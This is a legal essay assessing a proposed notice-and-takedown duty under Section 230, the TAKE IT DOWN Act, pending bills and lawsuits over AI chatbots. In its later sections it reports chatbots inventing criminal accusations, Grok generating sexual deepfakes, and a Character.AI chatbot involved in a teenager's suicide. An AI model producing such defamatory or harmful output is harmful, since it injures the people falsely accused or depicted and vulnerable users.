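Rustad and Koenig answer the free-speech objection mainly by saying that the duty they propose would not cover speech on matters of public concern. They take the idea from Higgins v. Kentucky Sports Radio (2019). John Higgins refereed a college basketball game that Kentucky lost, and angry fans sent him death threats and posted false messages about his business. He sued a radio company and two of its presenters, who had criticised him at length and discussed the fans' reviews of his business on air. A federal court dismissed the case because the broadcasts concerned a matter of public interest.

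The leading Supreme Court decision on speech of public concern is Snyder v. Phelps (2011). Members of the Westboro Baptist Church had picketed near a marine's funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". A jury awarded the marine's father millions of dollars for emotional distress, but the Court ruled 8–1 for the church. Speech is of public concern if it relates to a political, social or other matter of concern to the community, or is a subject of legitimate news interest. Judges must consider the speech's content, form and context, and whether it is offensive is irrelevant. The Court contrasted the picketing with a credit report about one business sent to five subscribers, which was a private matter.

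Vaccine disinformation would almost certainly fall within the exclusion, although Rustad and Koenig devote a section of their article to arguing that platforms should remove it. If a quarrel over a basketball referee is a matter of public concern, so is the safety of a vaccine given to hundreds of millions of people. The Supreme Court held in United States v. Alvarez (2012) that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. But the First Amendment does not protect fraud, such as a seller's lies about a fake cure to make money.

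The rule that only a "direct victim" may complain is another obstacle, because a takedown would come too late for someone who had already refused the vaccine and fallen ill. A manufacturer could complain that the post had damaged its product's reputation, but Rustad and Koenig probably don't want to let drug companies remove criticism of their products.

Terrorist content raises a different problem because Rustad and Koenig seem to treat "public concern" and "protected by the First Amendment" as the same thing, when they are not. Under Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the government may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A video praising an armed group will often not meet that test and so remain protected. A post urging a crowd to attack a nearby building would meet it, but it might still concern politics and so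 fall outside the proposed duty.

They also write that the First Amendment applies to defamation only "in rare cases", but it has shaped American defamation law since New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), which made it much harder for public officials to sue. The Constitution still allows many claims over false statements on public matters if the victim can prove enough fault. So the exclusion would deny a takedown to some people who could win in court, such as a private citizen falsely accused of a notorious crime.

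Despite these faults, the exclusion would have protected the accusation against Stratton Oakmont, since fraud in a public share offering is a matter of public concern. It would leave the duty in place for the fake profiles of Herrick and the videos of the athletes, where the speech has little public value and the victim can more easily show what is wrong. Rustad and Koenig would do better to keep the exclusion, drop vaccine disinformation from their list, and define terrorist content by the categories of speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected.

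Even then, a moderator would have to apply the test working from a complaint form, with other cases waiting, whereas the judge in Higgins reached a conclusion after reviewing the entire record.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has enacted a takedown duty for one kind of content. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including realistic images made with AI. It makes publishing them a crime and requires platforms to remove them on request. The criminal provisions took effect at once, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

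Since 19 May 2026, a platform that receives a valid request has had 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies, as Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* explains. The duty applies to websites, apps and other services that offer a forum for users' content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation.

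This differs from Rustad and Koenig's design in several ways:

- The Act covers far less content but far more platforms. It has no minimum number of users, so it can reach a company like Grindr.
- It sets a fixed deadline, whereas they ask only for "expeditious" removal.
- The platform must look for identical copies, which saves the victim from reporting each one.
- A federal agency enforces the removal duty. Rustad and Koenig want victims to enforce theirs, so that nobody has to wait for a regulator.
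- The Act has no putback procedure, and the Cato Institute points out that it sets no penalty for false or frivolous requests. Rustad and Koenig provide for both.

Herrick could use the Act against a fake profile that included an intimate picture of him, but not against one that used an ordinary photograph and his address.

The Act creates almost exactly the incentives that Wilkinson described. A platform risks $53,088 if it wrongly keeps an image, while the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The Cato Institute expects this to lead platforms, especially small ones with few staff, to delete satire, cartoons and lawful sexual material. The risk of wrongful removal seems smaller than it would be for defamation, because a moderator can at least see whether an image is intimate. But it is harder to tell whether the person agreed to its publication, and the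 platform has only 48 hours to find out.

The FTC has so far focused on getting platforms to comply. It sent warning letters before the deadline, and in May the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to submit them. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a tracking number and warns that the agency is investigating violations. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims what to do if 48 hours pass without a response.

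All of this targets platforms that remove too little. The Act does not require them to publish how many requests they refuse or how many lawful images they remove by mistake, so it may be years before anyone can tell whether Wilkinson's prediction has come true here. A counter-notice procedure would have produced some of that evidence and given wrongly accused users a remedy.

### What Congress is considering

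Some senators want to go much further than Rustad and Koenig, who write that Section 230 should be updated and not "burned down". The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which Lindsey Graham introduced with nine colleagues from both parties, would repeal the section. The repeal would take effect two years after the bill became law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Kids Online*. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in December 2025, which held a hearing on changing Section 230 the following March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026).

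Rustad and Koenig's plan is more careful than repeal, which would leave courts to choose again between the approaches in Cubby and Stratton Oakmont. Repeal would also not create notice requirements, putback or penalties for false complaints unless Congress added them.

The STOP CSAM Act, a narrower bill on child sexual abuse material, has a better chance of passing soon. It would let victims sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Senator Josh Hawley, one of its sponsors, told the Medill News Service that it "pierces the 230 immunity shield". A notice could help a victim prove that a platform knew about the material, but the bill would also make platforms liable for recklessness, whereas Rustad and Koenig require actual notice.

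The bill's supporters have attached it to the Senate's version of the annual defence act. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, Mullin (2026) wrote on 4 December that a vote was likely the following week and that the final text might include the bill. Mullin, who works for the EFF, opposes the bill because he thinks it threatens encrypted messaging, where the provider cannot read what users send.

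The Senate also passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026. It would let people sue over sexual deepfakes made without their consent, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November. Supporters will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027.

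## Whether notice-and-takedown can work for AI-generated content

Rustad and Koenig did not design their takedown procedure for AI, and its steps don't mention it. In their 2023 article, they predict that advances in AI, robotics and 3D printing will lead to new product liability cases (claims over defective goods). They also quote state attorneys general who listed deepfakes among the crimes that Section 230 enables. Other writers have had to work out what a takedown notice could achieve against a chatbot.

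Much depends on who produced the content. If someone makes a fake video with an AI tool and posts it on YouTube, YouTube is still hosting another person's content, just as if that person had filmed it. But if Google's chatbot generates a false accusation, no user wrote it, and Google may be an information content provider. Section 230 would then not protect Google, and ordinary tort law would apply without a new statute.

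### When users post AI-made content

The takedown duty Rustad and Koenig propose would apply to a deepfake as to any other post. The practical difficulty is volume, because someone with an image generator can post a new version minutes after the platform deletes the last one, and the 2023 proposal seems to require a new notice for each one.

Rustad and Koenig quote a lawyer who thought European platforms might install filters to stop users from reposting deleted content, which would amount to a "limited monitoring obligation". They don't say whether their own rule against monitoring would let Congress require such filters. A filter that looks for exact copies would miss a newly generated version. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers AI-made intimate images, has the same gap.

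States have tried to regulate election deepfakes themselves. California required large platforms to remove or label some of them, but a federal judge sided with X and the law's other challengers, holding that Section 230 overrode the law (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). In Minnesota, another federal judge rejected X's claim that Section 230 overrides that state's law (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). The Minnesota law punishes people who knowingly share election deepfakes and contains no takedown procedure. The California ruling suggests that only Congress can impose a takedown duty. The duty Rustad and Koenig propose would cover few election deepfakes anyway, because it excludes speech on matters of public concern.

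Hosts and creators are harder to tell apart when one company is both. Elon Musk's businesses make the chatbot Grok and run X. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer, sued Musk's company xAI in January 2026 over sexual deepfakes of her that Grok had made and users had shared on X, as Fortune (2026) reported. X can argue that it only hosted what its users posted, but that argument does not fit xAI, whose software made the images.

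xAI puts the blame on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Three Tennessee teenagers argue the opposite in their own suit, which says that Grok turned their photographs into such material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, thinks their case could show how far Section 230 extends.

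### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot's own words?

In February 2023, the Supreme Court heard Gonzalez v. Google, a case about YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Justice Gorsuch said at the hearing that AI now writes poetry and polemics, and that such content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and is not protected by Section 230, GZERO Media reports. Section 230 uses those verbs to describe software whose providers it protects. But Gorsuch asked the lawyers only to assume he was right, as a step towards a question about recommendations, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

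According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden when both were in the House of Representatives, also thinks it does not protect a chatbot's output. Wyden, now a senator, has taken the same view.

Jess Miers, a lawyer who then worked for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued in Techdirt in 2023 that Section 230 should protect chatbots. She reasoned that a chatbot answers a user's prompt with material derived from other people's writing, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites, and that courts have protected search engines. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune in 2025 that he expected courts to extend Section 230 as far as they could. Senator Hawley proposed a bill to exclude AI from Section 230's protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

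Krista Baughman represents Robby Starbuck, an activist who is suing Google over its chatbots. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman (2026) replies that Miers's kind of argument should fail if the falsehood did not exist until the chatbot produced it. She borrows First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh's point that people also build their sentences from words they have encountered before, yet are still liable for defamation.

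Baughman has the better argument about invented facts. Section 230 protection is more plausible when a chatbot accurately quotes a false web page. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, suggests the victim in that situation should generally pursue the original speaker. It would also shield the company from liability if a user had asked the chatbot to make up a scandal.

### What courts have decided

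Baughman wrote in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output. The two best-known rulings of 2025 did not settle the question.

Walters v. OpenAI arose after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and it replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe this and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The court also found that Walters had not shown fault or harm. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230, and the court did not decide whether it applied. Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued, so the case offers little evidence of what happens after a notice.

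Garcia v. Character Technologies concerned Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. He had been messaging a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a Game of Thrones character, including in his final moments, according to AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant* (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of his mother's claims proceed. Character.AI had relied on the First Amendment and had not raised Section 230. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

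In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss Bouck v. Meta under Section 230. The plaintiffs were investors who had lost money after seeing fraudulent share advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the swindlers had used Meta's AI advertising tool, and that it had written some of the false text and generated images. The judge reasoned that the swindlers may have inspired the language but that it was "still the creation of Meta". Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reads the ruling as a sign that Section 230 may not cover new material that a model produces.

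On the same day, the same judge dismissed Suddeth v. Meta, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had promoted similar advertisements. Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers had written all the content themselves.

The Bouck investors still lost in June, because their argument that Meta had helped write the advertisements made the case one about false statements in a share sale, and a federal securities law bars such suits under state law. Earlier in the case, Meta had said that software, not people, reviewed its advertisements. The judge answered that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not claim ignorance on that basis. If other courts agree, a platform could not ignore a takedown notice just because only software had processed it. Goldman thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the question of when a company is treated as knowing what its software has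 processed.

Starbuck's case is the closest to an ordinary defamation suit. He says Google's AI falsely called him a child rapist, among other things. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused in July to dismiss the case. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she said the early stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents. Google had argued that Starbuck misused developer tools to induce the errors, that he named nobody who believed them, and that he had not shown the degree of fault a public figure must prove. Particle.news' *Google Moves to Dismiss Robby Starbuck Defamation Suit Over AI Outputs* lists those grounds but not Section 230.

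These rulings suggest that AI companies cannot count on Section 230, but most came before any trial, and no appeals court has settled the point.

### Blocking a claim when there is no post to delete

Rustad and Koenig would require a takedown notice to give the exact location of a post. That would be of little use against a chatbot's false statement, which has no fixed location because the model generates each answer anew. Deleting one conversation would not stop the model from repeating the falsehood to the next user.

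As an alternative, Volokh tentatively argues in *Large Libel Models?* that an AI company might meet the "actual malice" test if it knows that its software is producing a particular falsehood and refuses to act. Public figures who sue for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Under Volokh's proposal, companies would in practice need a notice-and-blocking system, loosely modelled on the DMCA, to stop their software from repeating such a falsehood. They would not have to guess in advance which answers might be false.

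One of Volokh's experiments shows how this might work. In March 2023 he asked ChatGPT about a public figure whom he calls R.R. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT answered that R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and it supplied an invented Reuters quotation.

To complain, R.R. would first have to find out about the chatbot's answer, which would be difficult because a chatbot shows its answer to one user and may word it differently for the next. The James Madison Institute would require a notice to identify the exact prompt and output, so R.R. would also need a copy of the conversation.

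The company would then have to check the accusation. This should be easier than checking many human posts, since a guilty plea leaves a court record and Reuters can confirm whether it published the quotation. If the company accepted the complaint, it could have a second program check each answer before the user saw it, reject any that said R.R. had committed wire fraud, and make the chatbot try again.

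Such a filter could fail in several ways:

- It might be too narrow. A filter for "pleaded guilty to wire fraud" would miss "admitted swindling investors", or an answer that identified R.R. only by job title. A language model could recognise most rewordings, but checking every answer against a long list of complaints would add cost and delay.
- It might be too broad. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convicted criminal. A block like that affects everyone who shares the name, and it would also stop the chatbot from explaining that the accusation was false.
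- The model might be out of reach. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy without the filter.
- The complaint might be dishonest. Someone who really had pleaded guilty could try to hide it, and no author would be there to send a counter-notice and ask for putback.

Volokh's test does not require a perfect filter, since a company that honestly tries to block a falsehood is hardly refusing to act. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google may show whether courts accept Volokh's theory. Starbuck says he sent Google several cease-and-desist letters over about two years, according to Particle.news' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google, Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes*.

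Some people think AI companies should be immune from such claims. Volokh writes in *The First Stab Theory* that the best argument for immunity is that a chatbot's answer can be a valuable first attempt at research. He also argues, in a post on *Large Libel Models*, that a warning about errors does not protect a company from liability. The Walters court, however, gave such warnings considerable weight.

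I would not extend Rustad and Koenig's safe harbor to chatbots. The safe harbor would help victims of users' posts because Section 230 now leaves them with almost no claim against the platform. But a private person whom a chatbot defames can usually sue for negligence, whether or not anyone has sent a notice. If AI companies were liable only after notice, that person would lose any claim for earlier harm. Blocking is still worth requiring as a remedy, in addition to existing liability.

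### Product liability as a way around Section 230

Rustad and Koenig's prediction about AI follows a long discussion of Amazon, in which they call "the Amazon ruling an important precedent". The case they discuss at greatest length is Oberdorf v. Amazon (2019). Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar through Amazon from a seller called The Furry Gang. The collar broke, and the leash sprang back and blinded her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the seller.

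A panel of the Third Circuit held that Amazon was itself a seller under Pennsylvania law. Amazon could therefore be strictly liable, meaning Oberdorf would have to prove only that the collar was defective and had injured her, not that Amazon had been careless. Section 230 did not bar claims about Amazon's part in the sale, but it did bar the claim that Amazon should have added a warning to its website.

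Rustad and Koenig make too much of the Oberdorf decision. The full court vacated it the following month when it agreed to rehear the case, as they acknowledge in a footnote. In 2020 the court asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court whether Amazon was a seller, but the parties settled before it answered. Oberdorf therefore has no force as precedent. Rustad and Koenig may have meant State Farm v. Amazon, which they discuss just before their remark about AI. In that Wisconsin case, a faulty tap adapter flooded a house. Either way, the rulings concerned physical goods, and treating an app as a product requires a further step.

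Courts have begun to take that step. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. Their claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. The judge in Garcia similarly treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. A Massachusetts court has held that Section 230 does not protect Meta from claims that Instagram's design harms children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*.

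The Cato Institute and other defenders of Section 230 object to using product liability to get around it. Meta is fighting such a suit in Los Angeles, where it has asked a judge to throw out a verdict that it and Google harmed a young woman's mental health. It argues that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). A Delaware court accepted a similar argument in October 2025, when it dismissed a suit against Snap, Apple and Verizon. The court thought the design claims were really about material a predator had created (Goldman, *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*). Herrick's design claims against Grindr had failed in much the same way. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on appeals did not resolve the disagreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the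 one question Meta needed answered*).

The objection is weaker against a chatbot, because the company cannot blame a user for words that its own model wrote. But a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. In a suit claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Complaints could matter in cases like this even without a takedown law, since a company that has received fifty reports of the same dangerous fault will struggle to argue that the next injury was unforeseeable.
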